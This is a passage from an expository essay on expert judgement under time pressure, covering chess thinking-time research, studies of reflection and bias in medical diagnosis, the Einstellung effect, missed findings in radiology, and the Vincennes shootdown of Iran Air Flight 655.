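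Suppose that half of all positions are easy and half are hard. The unhurried player gets 84 per cent right and the hurried one 74 per cent, so time pressure lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. But someone who sees only the unhurried player's games will find that she is right 98 per cent of the time in positions she usually decides quickly and 69 per cent in those she usually decides slowly. If he ignores the difference in difficulty, he may conclude that thinking longer makes her less accurate.

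Vidulich and Tsang find that time pressure harms grandmasters, while Sunde and colleagues find that professionals' quicker moves are better. These findings are compatible because the blitz tournament made players decide on less evidence in all kinds of positions, whereas the professionals' thinking times mainly reflect how hard they found each position.

Sunde and colleagues think the standard drift-diffusion model is still incomplete. They say it predicts that longer thought improves decisions of equal difficulty, but they found that slower decisions were worse after controlling for difficulty. In the version above, longer thought improves accuracy only if the player raises her bound. If *v* and *a* both stay the same, a decision that happens to take longer is exactly as accurate as a quick one, because she always stops with the same amount of evidence. Slower decisions are not worse in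 either case.

They prefer an extended version, developed by Drew Fudenberg, Philipp Strack and Tomasz Strzalecki, in which the player does not know beforehand how much better one move is than the other. Thinking longer still gives her more information, which by itself should improve her choice. But she stops early when the evidence is strong or when she quickly understands what the position requires. Over many decisions, these two effects can outweigh the benefit of the extra information.

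For example, two grandmasters may reach a position that is equally difficult for both by every engine-based measure. One specialises in that opening and sees the right plan at once, while the other has to search for it. The specialist has a higher drift, so she is faster and more often right.

In the extended model, a player can also have a good reason to stop before she is sure. If two moves still look about equally good after fifteen minutes, she may infer that they probably are, and that more thought is unlikely to be worth the time. She then settles for less evidence than she would have at the start. Her late decisions would be less accurate on average, but stopping could still be sensible.

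The support for this explanation is indirect. Sunde and colleagues showed that their results are consistent with the extended model, but nobody observed how strong the evidence seemed to the players. Chess also offers far more than two moves, and a player may think of the best one only after several minutes. The model does not represent that kind of discovery, because its total moves steadily between two known options.

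### Spending time where it pays

The model also shows why a player should not simply spend the most time on the hardest positions. Raising the bound from 1 to 2 improves her accuracy by about ten points in the easy position, using 1.2 extra units of time, and by about nine points in the hard one, using 2.8. If a mistake is equally harmful in both, an extra unit of time is worth more in the easy position, so skilled deliberation includes choosing which decisions to spend time on.

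Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, used more than 12 million online games to test whether players think longer in positions where thinking helps more. They ran the chess engine Stockfish twice on each position, once with almost no search and once with a deep search. They measured the benefit of thinking as how much the deep search's move improved the player's chance of winning compared with the other move.

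In one example position, the best move according to the shallow search is to capture a pawn with the queen. The deep search shows that this capture lets White sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, and that Black should offer to exchange queens instead, so thinking is very valuable in this position. In another position, both searches give the same capture, so thinking gains nothing.

Russek and colleagues found that players thought longer when thinking was more useful, in all 11 time limits they studied. In games with ten minutes per player, players spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when deep search would improve their chance of winning by 40 percentage points than when it would not help. In one-minute games the difference was about 0.67 seconds, the same share of the starting time.

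Players cannot know in advance whether thinking will change their minds, so Russek and colleagues also estimated how useful thinking would seem beforehand. This estimate predicted thinking times better. Players spent longer on positions where several moves looked promising, even when the move that had looked best at first turned out to be the best.

This also helps explain why slow moves contain more errors. Players slow down in positions where the obvious move is likely to be wrong, and they make a mistake there if they don't find the right one.

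Stronger players matched their thinking time more closely to how much thinking would help than weaker players did, a difference Russek and colleagues describe as reliable but modest. This finding gives some support to Vidulich and Tsang's view that elite experts stand out by relying on intuition unless a problem requires deliberation. However, players may use recognition to judge that a position is dangerous and needs calculation. If so, skill in allocating time depends partly on stored patterns, and the two explanations of expertise are hard to separate even with data from 12 million games.

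Players also have to consider how the time they use now will affect their chance of winning later. Russek and colleagues measured how that chance fell as a player's clock ran down. Spending a few seconds lowers it slightly when there are minutes left and a lot when there are only seconds, and a long think lowers it more than the effect of several short ones would suggest. A player who responded perfectly to these effects would speed up as her time ran out. Real players adjusted less than that, and they made their slowest moves in the middle of the game. Some of the difference is probably because they had memorised openings, so they had plenty of time early on but nothing to work out.

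Vidulich and Tsang believe that the same skill is valuable outside chess. After birds disabled the engines of his airliner in 2009, Captain Chesley Sullenberger had less than four minutes before he landed it on the Hudson River. He deliberated over several options in that time, even though he had never been able to practise a water landing in a simulator.

Training may also lead people to deliberate more often without slowing them down. Sabrina Cohen-Hatton and Robert Honey trained experienced fire commanders to consider their goals, the likely consequences of an action and whether its benefits justified the risks. After the training, the commanders more often formed explicit plans before acting, and they responded to unexpected events just as quickly as before. Klein's commanders rarely compared options, perhaps partly because of how they had learned to work and not only because fires allow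 little time.

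## Does slower reasoning prevent diagnostic errors?

Chess players are less accurate under time pressure, even though their slowest moves are often their worst. Doctors also work under time limits, and many writers on medical error advise them to slow down. Researchers usually test this advice with written cases that have a known diagnosis. Most of their participants are residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty.

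### Two explanations of diagnostic error

Pat Croskerry thinks that many diagnostic errors come from biases in fast, intuitive (Type 1) thinking. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 1*, add that doctors are more prone to these biases when they are tired, short of sleep or overloaded. In all the remedies they discuss, the doctor deliberately switches to analytical (Type 2) thinking to check a judgement she has not yet examined. *Bias*, which takes the same position, describes analytical thinking as "the gatekeeper for the final diagnostic decision". Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie, in *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, suggest that doctors have been reluctant to learn from cognitive science partly because they have traditionally seen medicine as an art as well as a science.

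*Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, 2024) argues that errors occur in both fast and slow thinking, and that they come from a lack of access to the right knowledge rather than from a faulty process. *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024) also attributes errors to a lack of knowledge, meaning mainly experience of patients rather than textbook facts. It also argues that experienced doctors use analysis mostly to confirm their first ideas.

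Suppose a doctor at the end of a night shift diagnoses migraine in a patient who has meningitis. Croskerry would suspect that she knows the signs of meningitis but stopped at the first diagnosis that seemed to fit. If so, she could have avoided the error by pausing to check. Norman would suspect that she has seen too few cases of meningitis to recognise this one, and so could have examined the patient for another ten minutes and still sent him home.

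Reviews of past errors lend support to Croskerry's side. Mark Graber and colleagues examined 100 diagnostic errors and linked about two-thirds of them to a cognitive bias, most commonly premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis before gathering or considering enough information. But such reviewers already know that the diagnosis was wrong. Pelaccia and colleagues describe an experiment in which Laura Zwaan asked members of a society for improving diagnosis to look for biases in written case accounts. The members found twice as many when the last sentence revealed that the diagnosis was wrong, and they agreed no better than chance on which biases were present. Case reviews therefore can't establish how many errors come from bias.

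Courses on bias have not reduced errors either. Jonathan Sherbino randomly assigned senior medical students to learn strategies for catching their own biases, and they made as many errors on test cases as students who had not learned them. In another experiment, a checklist of possible diagnoses improved accuracy, while a checklist with questions such as "Did I consider the inherent flaws of heuristic thinking?" did not. These results are evidence against teaching people about biases, but weaker evidence that biases cause few errors, because people may know about a bias and still be affected by it.

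### Telling doctors to hurry or to take care

In *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues gave 20 internal medicine cases to second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools. They told 96 residents to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and 108 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The quick group spent 69 seconds on each case and got 44.5 per cent right, compared with 89 seconds and 45.0 per cent for the careful group.

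With about 4,000 diagnoses, the result is fairly precise. If each diagnosis is treated as independent, the true effect of the instruction to be careful probably lies between a loss of three percentage points and a gain of four. However, the researchers compared residents from 2010 with residents from 2011 instead of assigning them to groups at random. If the 2011 residents were slightly weaker, that could have hidden a real benefit of taking care.

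In both groups, wrong diagnoses took 17 seconds longer than correct ones, probably because doctors, like chess players, take longer over problems they find hard.

Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016) got a very different result in *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?* They randomly divided 42 senior residents in Saudi Arabia into two groups and gave them eight cases. After each case, a message told one group that they were behind schedule. Those residents averaged 96 seconds per case and an accuracy score of 0.33, compared with 152 seconds and 0.51 in the other group. In a second experiment by Alqahtani in 2018, residents who thought they were behind schedule also did worse.

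The message may have harmed accuracy by making the residents anxious as well as by making them hurry. Hooftman, Olson and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects in *Time pressure in diagnosing written clinical cases*. They gave 42 American residents cases with either a long or a short limit on reading time, set one standard deviation above or below the average time earlier residents had needed. They also told the residents, truthfully or not, that they would have enough time or that their time was restricted. The table shows how often the residents were right.

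| | Long limit | Short limit |
|---|---|---|
| Told they had enough time | 45.0% | 44.6% |
| Told that time was restricted | 49.4% | 34.1% |
| All cases | 47.2% | 39.4% |

The residents felt more pressure when they expected too little time. Hooftman and colleagues conclude that a real limit lowers accuracy and that the feeling of pressure does not. The table supports this less clearly than they suggest. The short limit made no difference when residents thought they had enough time, but lowered accuracy by 15 points when they had been warned. The overall gap of eight points, in 326 diagnoses, could easily be due to chance. The reported odds ratio for the time limit (1.93) is close to the ratio for the cases with a warning, in the second row (1.9), and well above the ratio for all cases (1.4), so the significant result seems to come from the cases with a warning. The limit and the warning may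 lower accuracy only in combination, but the difference between the two rows could also be due to chance.

The three experiments put residents under pressure in different ways. Norman and colleagues told one group to be quick and the other to be careful. According to Hooftman and colleagues, the quick group had 72 seconds per case (30 minutes for 25 cases) and the careful group had two minutes (40 minutes for 20). The careful group left about a quarter of its time unused. The experiment is therefore good evidence that doctors who already have enough time gain little from being told to use more of it, but poor evidence about what happens when they have too little. Alqahtani and colleagues cut the time spent per case by 56 seconds, nearly three times the difference between Norman's groups. Hooftman and colleagues set a short limit, at which the computer stopped residents before they had finished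 reading in 28 per cent of cases.

The cases also differed in difficulty. Hooftman and colleagues chose difficult ones and point out that Norman's included easier ones, which residents could probably recognise quickly. When Alqahtani and colleagues re-examined their data, they found that time pressure had reduced accuracy only among doctors of intermediate experience, and only on cases that were not too difficult. This is plausible, because the extra minute doesn't help a doctor who recognises a disease at once or one who has never learned about it. But they had not planned this analysis, and 42 residents are very few for an analysis by both experience and case difficulty.

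Doctors can often tell from a short look whether an image is normal. Pelaccia and colleagues report an experiment in which residents and senior doctors judged electrocardiograms and chest X-rays as normal or abnormal after seeing them for between 0.175 seconds and one second. They were correct about 70 to 83 per cent of the time, and longer looks improved accuracy only slightly. In a second experiment, accuracy hardly changed between five and 20 seconds, because doctors who looked for longer found more real abnormalities but also reported more false ones. Judging whether an image is normal is much simpler than working out what is wrong with a patient, so these times don't apply to a full diagnosis.

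A deadline can also change decisions without making anyone work faster. Hooftman and colleagues cite a study of hospitals that cut their target time for giving pneumonia patients a first antibiotic dose from eight hours to four. The average time to the first dose was already far below four hours and barely changed, but doctors diagnosed pneumonia less accurately. They may have begun to treat doubtful cases as pneumonia to avoid missing the target.

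### Recently seen cases

Availability bias is the tendency to overestimate how likely something is because examples of it come easily to mind. The trainees made this kind of error when they repeated an earlier patient's diagnosis because the new patient had the same job. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010) deliberately induced the bias in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*. Residents first read several cases with a diagnosis attached and judged whether it was correct. They then diagnosed new cases quickly, some of which resembled an earlier case but had a different cause.

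Second-year residents tended to give the earlier diagnosis to the look-alike cases, and a single earlier case of a disease was enough to cause this, according to Health Imaging's *JAMA*. Both first- and second-year residents became more accurate when they went back to the cases and analysed the findings in a structured way. They had no new information, so they must already have known enough to solve some of the cases they had got wrong. This is good evidence for Croskerry's view, at least for errors of this kind.

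Reading about a disease can be enough to bias a doctor's diagnoses. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, they scored 0.56 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other.

Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, used Mamede's method with 117 residents but did not produce a measurable bias. They also compared each resident's correct diagnoses, which took 115 seconds on average, with that resident's incorrect ones, which took 129 seconds on average. Earlier studies had compared quick doctors with slow ones, so the quick ones might have been better diagnosticians. Comparing diagnoses by the same resident ruled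 out that explanation, but harder cases could still account for both the longer times and the errors.

In the same study, wrong diagnoses that matched an earlier case took 115 seconds, the same as correct diagnoses, while other errors took 136. The difference could be due to chance, and some of the matching errors probably had nothing to do with the earlier case. If the difference is real, the average time for all errors is misleading. Suppose that a doctor makes 20 errors, of which four are caused by bias and take 115 seconds each, and the other 16 take 136. Her errors take 132 seconds on average, well above the 115 for her correct diagnoses, even though a fifth of them were just as quick. The finding that errors are slow on average therefore does not refute Croskerry's claim that many of them come from fast thinking.

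In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (2026), Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues found more direct evidence that some errors are associated with reduced reading time. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students cases in which a striking but misleading detail appeared at the beginning, appeared at the end or was left out.

| | No misleading detail | Detail at the end | Detail at the beginning |
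|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Errors that matched the detail (0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Seconds per word | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

When the detail came first, the students read the case about 11 per cent faster and did worst. They had probably settled on a diagnosis and paid less attention to what followed. Al Essa and colleagues point out that the students could also have read on mainly to confirm their first idea. The students had been told to work quickly and reminded that first impressions are often correct, which probably made both more likely. When the detail came last, it misled them almost as often, but their reading speed did not clearly change, so hasty reading cannot explain all the errors.

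### Deliberate reflection on one case

The structured analysis Mamede uses is called deliberate reflection. *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) gives a detailed version. A doctor can apply its steps to one of the cases Al Essa and colleagues used.

A 45-year-old lawyer has persistent pain in his upper abdomen, which he attributes to stress. He had an operation for prostate cancer five years ago, and nobody has checked recently whether the cancer has returned. He has also had a duodenal ulcer, smokes 40 cigarettes a day and has drunk heavily. He has spider naevi (small red marks with fine blood vessels spreading from the centre) on his chest. His abdomen and ankles are slightly swollen, his liver has an irregular surface and his testicles are very small. Blood tests show anaemia and abnormal liver function.

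The doctor writes down her first diagnosis. Suppose it is recurrent prostate cancer, as the misleading detail suggests. She then lists the findings that support this diagnosis, the findings that count against it, and the expected findings that are absent. She does the same for each alternative. Her table might look like this.

| | Recurrent prostate cancer | Liver cirrhosis | Duodenal ulcer |
|---|---|---|---|
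| For | Earlier cancer, anaemia, irregular liver | Heavy drinking, irregular liver, swollen abdomen and ankles, spider naevi, small testicles | Earlier ulcer, pain in the upper abdomen, smoking, anaemia |
| Against | Spider naevi | Nothing strong | Irregular liver, spider naevi |
| Expected but absent | Bone pain, trouble urinating | Enlarged spleen | Pain linked to meals |

Next, she rates how likely each diagnosis is. She underlines the findings that several diagnoses share and circles those that belong to only one. The irregular liver hardly helps her choose between cancer and cirrhosis, because cancer that has spread to the liver can also cause this. The small testicles are less useful than they seem, because hormone treatment for prostate cancer can shrink them too. The spider naevi are the best evidence, since they are common in cirrhosis and prostate cancer doesn't explain them. If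 they are ten times as likely with cirrhosis as with recurrent cancer, they change odds of 3 to 1 for cancer into 10 to 3 for cirrhosis, the correct diagnosis.

A doctor who merely slows down might reread the case and notice the prostate cancer again. Deliberate reflection makes her look for evidence against her first idea and consider each finding under more than one diagnosis. But she still has to know what the findings mean. A student who doesn't know that spider naevi are a sign of liver disease will leave them out of the table or put them in the wrong column.

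### How much reflection helps

Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, reviewed 44 studies with 4,380 participants and pooled the results of those on guided reflection. Guided reflection improved diagnosis by 0.38 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52), so the average doctor who reflects would do better than about 65 per cent of doctors who don't. The reviewers did not pool the studies of other methods, such as workshops on bias and instructions to think analytically, because those studies had methodological problems.

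The benefit depends on when and how doctors reflect. *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis* (Mamede and Schmidt, 2017) reviewed 31 experiments and other empirical studies. Reflection improved accuracy when doctors used it to check a diagnosis they had already made, especially if specific instructions made them confront the evidence in the case. Other forms of reflection, such as being generally careful throughout the diagnosis, had mixed results.

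Experienced specialists can also benefit from analysing their first diagnosis. *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* (Bass, Geddes and colleagues, 2013) reports a study in which six residents and nine kidney specialists with more than ten years' experience were given ten cases. The specialists' first diagnoses, based on a few opening facts, were right 31 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent after they had received the rest of the case and analysed it. The residents improved from 40 to 70 per cent. Much of the gain may have come from the extra facts, and no group received those facts without instructions to analyse them. About a third of the final diagnoses were still wrong, although the cases contained enough information to solve them.

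Reflection seems to help people less when they know less. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students kept their first diagnosis in 83 per cent of cases. When they did change it, they were as likely to abandon a correct diagnosis as to correct a wrong one. They could often name the right diagnosis as an alternative but couldn't tell that it was right. In an earlier experiment by Mamede, careful analysis helped residents only with complex cases and students only with simple ones. Presumably the residents didn't need to analyse the simple cases, and the students didn't know enough for analysis to help with the complex ones.

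Sandra Monteiro, who works with Norman, tested what doctors do with a second look when nobody tells them how to use it. She asked 47 residents to diagnose 16 cases quickly, then to reconsider all the evidence and change any diagnosis they wished. They spent 97 seconds on a case at first and 17 seconds reconsidering it. They changed only 60 of 745 diagnoses, which raised the number of fully correct ones from 309 to 322. Half of the residents could see the whole case again, while the others saw only the patient's main complaint and a photograph. Those with the full case changed more diagnoses, but this did not make them more accurate.

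The diagnoses that Monteiro's residents changed had been worse than average, so the residents had some idea of where they had gone wrong. But they changed only 28 of the 158 completely wrong diagnoses, and the new answers averaged 0.5 points out of 2. Seventeen seconds is too short to list the evidence for several diagnoses. Most of the residents probably used the chance to reflect to confirm what they already thought.

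Reminders have not worked much better. O’Sullivan and Schofield’s *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (2019) reports a randomised trial of a tool meant to make doctors pause and question their reasoning on cases designed to mislead them. According to *Diagnostic Reboot*, the tool used the mnemonic "SLOW" and made no difference to accuracy. Mamede found that residents did better after hearing that their teachers had struggled with the cases, but she could not repeat the result with new cases.

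### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Silvia Mamede has worked on both sides of this dispute. She wrote *Cognitive debiasing 1* with Croskerry, but her 2020 experiment tested whether knowledge could protect doctors from bias. She and her colleagues trained each of 91 second-year residents in Brazil on diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. The residents spent two hours practising deliberate reflection on such cases and comparing their tables with experts' tables. They paid particular attention to discriminating features, the findings that help a doctor choose between similar diseases.

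A week later, each resident saw a case of either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. They then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled each disease, but all six had other causes. Each resident had trained on only one group of diseases and had just seen a misleading example from only one, so the scores fall into four types, with or without relevant training and with or without a misleading example.

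| | Had just seen a misleading example | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on this group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Trained on the other group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The misleading example lowered accuracy among residents who had not trained on similar diseases and had almost no effect on those who had, though even the trained residents got fewer than half the cases right. Croskerry is right that a recent case can cause errors, since the example did not change what the untrained residents knew. But knowledge can prevent those errors without any warning about bias, as Norman argues. The training had also taught reflection, but it helped only with the diseases that the residents had studied, so a general habit of care cannot explain its benefit.

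Lack of knowledge and bias are harder to separate as explanations than their supporters suggest. Norman and colleagues include a lack of *access* to knowledge. A doctor who knows the signs of meningitis but thinks only of migraine lacks that access when she needs it, which is very close to what Croskerry means by a bias. If every error that better recall could have prevented counts as a knowledge error, hardly any evidence could show that bias caused one. A more useful distinction is whether the doctor can correct the error from what she already knows. The residents in Mamede's 2010 study corrected some of their errors when they went back over the same case, but the medical students who changed right answers to wrong ones as often as wrong ones to right apparently could not.

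Doctors who fail to use knowledge they already have need a way to bring it to mind, but if they lack the knowledge, they need more teaching. Pelaccia and colleagues recommend that trainees see many varied cases, with prompt feedback, and compare diseases that look alike. They cite an experiment by Rose Hatala in which students who practised reading electrocardiograms with different diagnoses mixed together were about 50 per cent more accurate on new ones than students who practised one diagnosis at a time.

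An instruction to slow down gives a doctor more time but no new question to ask, and she will often spend that time on the diagnosis she already favours. If she lacks knowledge of the correct disease, more time won't supply it. If she has that knowledge, she still needs a reason to think of the disease, such as a finding that her first diagnosis can't explain. Deliberate reflection makes her look for such a finding. Although advice to take longer does little good, a time limit can do harm, because a doctor who hasn't finished reading the case may never reach the finding that would have changed her mind.

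Reflection takes too long to use on every patient. In one experiment, participants who used a similar procedure on half of 16 written cases took about two hours in all, and it did not improve their overall accuracy. In an editorial on Mamede's 2010 experiment, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), Stephen Pauker and John Wong warned that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical". A doctor can do that only if she has some sign of which diagnoses to doubt. If Staal's tentative finding is right, she can't use speed to spot errors caused by a recent case, because they come to her as quickly as correct answers.

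## How a familiar pattern hides a better answer

Residents who had just seen a misleading case sometimes repeated its diagnosis even though they knew enough to do better. A pattern learned over many years can also mislead people, even in chess, where players get quick and accurate feedback. When a familiar solution keeps someone from finding a better one, psychologists call it the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

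### The water jars

The American psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with problems about measuring water using jars. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić and McLeod (2014) describe one in which the solver must measure out exactly 100 units with jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. The solver fills the largest jar, then pours off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

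Luchins gave people five problems that this method solved, then some that also had a shorter solution. Suppose the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units and the target is 20. The practised method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is quicker to fill the 23-unit jar and pour off 3. More than 80 per cent of people missed the shorter method. Luchins then set a problem that only the shorter method could solve. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, for example, the practised method leaves 42, while 28 − 3 gives the answer. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that 64 per cent failed this problem, compared with 5 per cent of people who had not done the five practice problems.

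More practice with the long method makes people do worse later, as Crooks and McNeil found in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (2009). Familiar material can produce the same effect without a practice session. In *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* (2014), Ellis and Reingold asked people to make a five-letter word from three letters printed together and two of three separate letters. People did worse when the letters printed together already spelled a word. Someone might therefore find "crank" harder to see in ARC, K, N and M than in RCA, K, N and M.

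### A checkmate that hides a shorter one

Good chess players all know the smothered mate, in which a player sacrifices her queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's escape square and then gives checkmate with a knight. In 1990 Pertti Saariluoma gave 12 players four problems that could be solved with a smothered mate, followed by a position where the smothered mate worked but there were also two shorter solutions. Ten of the 12 missed both shorter solutions. He then let them practise one of these and showed them the position again. They found the solution they had practised but still missed the other.

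Bilalić and colleagues left out the practice problems, because strong players already know the smothered mate well. They showed 34 players a position with a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar mate in three, and asked for the shortest win, with no time limit. Anyone who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one black bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the shorter one. Another 24 weaker players saw only this altered position. The table shows how many found the shorter mate. (Candidate Master is another name for the Expert class.)

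| | Average rating | Smothered mate possible | Smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2554 | 100% | Not shown |
| International Masters | 2443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 2129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | Not shown | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | Not shown | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | Not shown | 0% |

Everyone who had missed the shorter mate found it once the bishop was moved, so they had the knowledge they needed. With the smothered mate available, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and Masters did about as well as Class B players. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the familiar solution lowered performance by about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points. A player can expect to score about 3 per cent of the available points against an opponent rated 600 points higher.

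This first estimate is rough because it comes from one position and small groups. The Candidate Masters' score of zero is also almost as close to the score of Class B, where one player in eight succeeded, as it is to that of Class C. A second experiment supports the estimate better. Players had to find the best move in four positions where a familiar move was good but a less familiar one was better. Grandmasters and International Masters found it 92 per cent of the time, Masters 69 per cent and Candidate Masters 35 per cent. When the familiar move was ruled out, Class A, B and C players scored 91, 66 and 47 per cent, so the gap was again about three standard deviations.

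Other strong players badly underestimated the effect, because the better answer seems obvious once someone knows it. The researchers showed 12 of them both mates in the first position and asked how many players would find the shorter one. The 12 predicted 74 per cent of Masters and 59 per cent of Candidate Masters, but the true figures were 18 and 0 per cent.

### Attention to the first idea

All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes how the researchers tracked the eye movements of two new groups of Candidate Masters to find out why so many failed. One group saw the position with both mates and the other saw the altered position. The researchers measured how long the players looked at squares that mattered for only one of the two mates.

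Players in the first group said they were looking for a shorter solution, but they kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate, and none of them found it. Players in the second group at first looked equally at both sets of squares, then concentrated on the right ones shortly before announcing the answer. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that an active schema directs attention towards whatever is relevant to it and away from everything else. The person then finds mostly evidence that fits the schema, and believes she has searched with an open mind.

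Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found a similar effect among 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. In one position, a familiar attack in the corner was good but a move elsewhere was better. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move, and they kept looking at that corner until they decided. The nine experts who chose one of the best moves gradually looked at the corner less.

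Eye movements alone can't prove that misdirected attention caused the failures. A player who has found nothing better will keep checking the best move he has, so the looking could be partly a result of the failure. Looking at the familiar area can also be useful. Sheridan and Reingold noticed that the successful experts often glanced back at the corner, apparently to see how their new move would affect the pieces there.

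In three other positions, the familiar move was a blunder. None of the experts chose it, and most of the novices avoided it too. Players have a reason to look for another idea when they discover that their first one fails, so a familiar answer is most likely to hide a better one when it works well enough that they find no fault with it. Klein's expert, who imagines carrying out her plan and acts if it works, would catch the blunder but could easily miss the better move.

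### Stopping too early

Biased attention could explain the chess results, but so could giving up the search too soon. The Candidate Masters who missed the three-move mate typically spent only eight seconds looking for it after seeing the smothered mate, although they had unlimited time. In the eye-movement study, a comparable group who saw only the altered position took 37 seconds to find the same mate. They probably spent some of that time discovering that the smothered mate no longer worked. Even so, a player who stops after eight seconds may well miss the three-move mate even if his attention is not biased.

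The players who succeeded took about as long as those who failed, so Bilalić and colleagues reject the idea that the stronger players simply searched for longer. The similar times are a good reason to think the stronger players knew more, but they don't show that the weaker players would still have failed if they had searched for a minute. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to make players keep looking after they had found the familiar solution.

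Stopping early is often sensible. In a real game, a player who has found a forced mate in five gains nothing by finding one in three. But a radiologist who finds a broken rib and stops looking may miss a tumour. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that radiologists who have found one abnormality are more likely to overlook another in the same image. Researchers call this satisfaction of search, though they still dispute whether it happens because people stop looking or because the first finding biases where they look.

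### Missed findings in scans

People can also miss something in plain view because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In an experiment by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013), 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of them missed the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

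The experiment shows that a trained person can look at a large object and not notice it while searching for something else. It is weak evidence that expert schemas cause such errors, because all 25 people without medical training who did the same task also missed the gorilla. The radiologists were much better at finding the nodules. The gorilla was irrelevant to their task, and ignoring irrelevant shapes is part of reading a scan well.

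A later study is more relevant to patients because it tested whether radiologists missed disease. Fifty radiologists searched chest scans for nodules, and the final scan also contained a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, while the radiologists were searching inside it, which may be why more of them missed it. Neither years of experience nor the number of chest scans read each week predicted who would notice.

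Hults and colleagues warn that this was not a pure test of inattentional blindness, since radiologists know that scans can contain other abnormalities and may have been watching for them. The distinction affects the remedy. People who do well on tests of vigilance are less likely to miss a second target of a kind they are looking for, but an analysis of 38 articles found that such abilities hardly predict who will notice something entirely unexpected. Hiring more vigilant radiologists might therefore reduce only the first kind of error.

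Radiologists can miss far fewer lesions when they know what kind to look for. In another study that Hults and colleagues describe, neuroradiologists doing routine readings of brain scans missed known lesions in 21 of 60 patients. Two radiologists who had been told to look for that kind of lesion missed it in four or five patients on average. However, every patient in the study had a lesion, so the comparison can't show how many false alarms the more specific instruction would cause.

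### Expected values taken for observations

In the cases so far, people failed to notice or consider something. A schema can also lead them to report something that isn't there, as when people remembered books in an office that had none. This can happen even while they are looking. In a 1949 experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, people briefly saw playing cards with the colours reversed. Some reported a black three of hearts as red, even after seeing it for a whole second.

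Chess players make similar mistakes. Two of the eight experts who chose the familiar attack in Sheridan and Reingold's study thought it forced checkmate, although a defending piece prevented this. They had recognised the pattern correctly but assumed its usual result. More time would not necessarily help someone making this kind of error, because she thinks she has already seen the fact she needs to check.

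### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew knew of intelligence reports that Iran had moved F-14 fighters there.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It found that a crew member had linked the airliner to an identification code used by military aircraft. The ship's recordings showed that the airliner sent only a civilian code. The military code may have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Crew members then reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, but the recordings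 showed it climbing steadily. The cruiser fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

The first public account, from Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, contained similar errors. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his account with Fogarty's findings.

| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's inquiry |
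|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside its normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |

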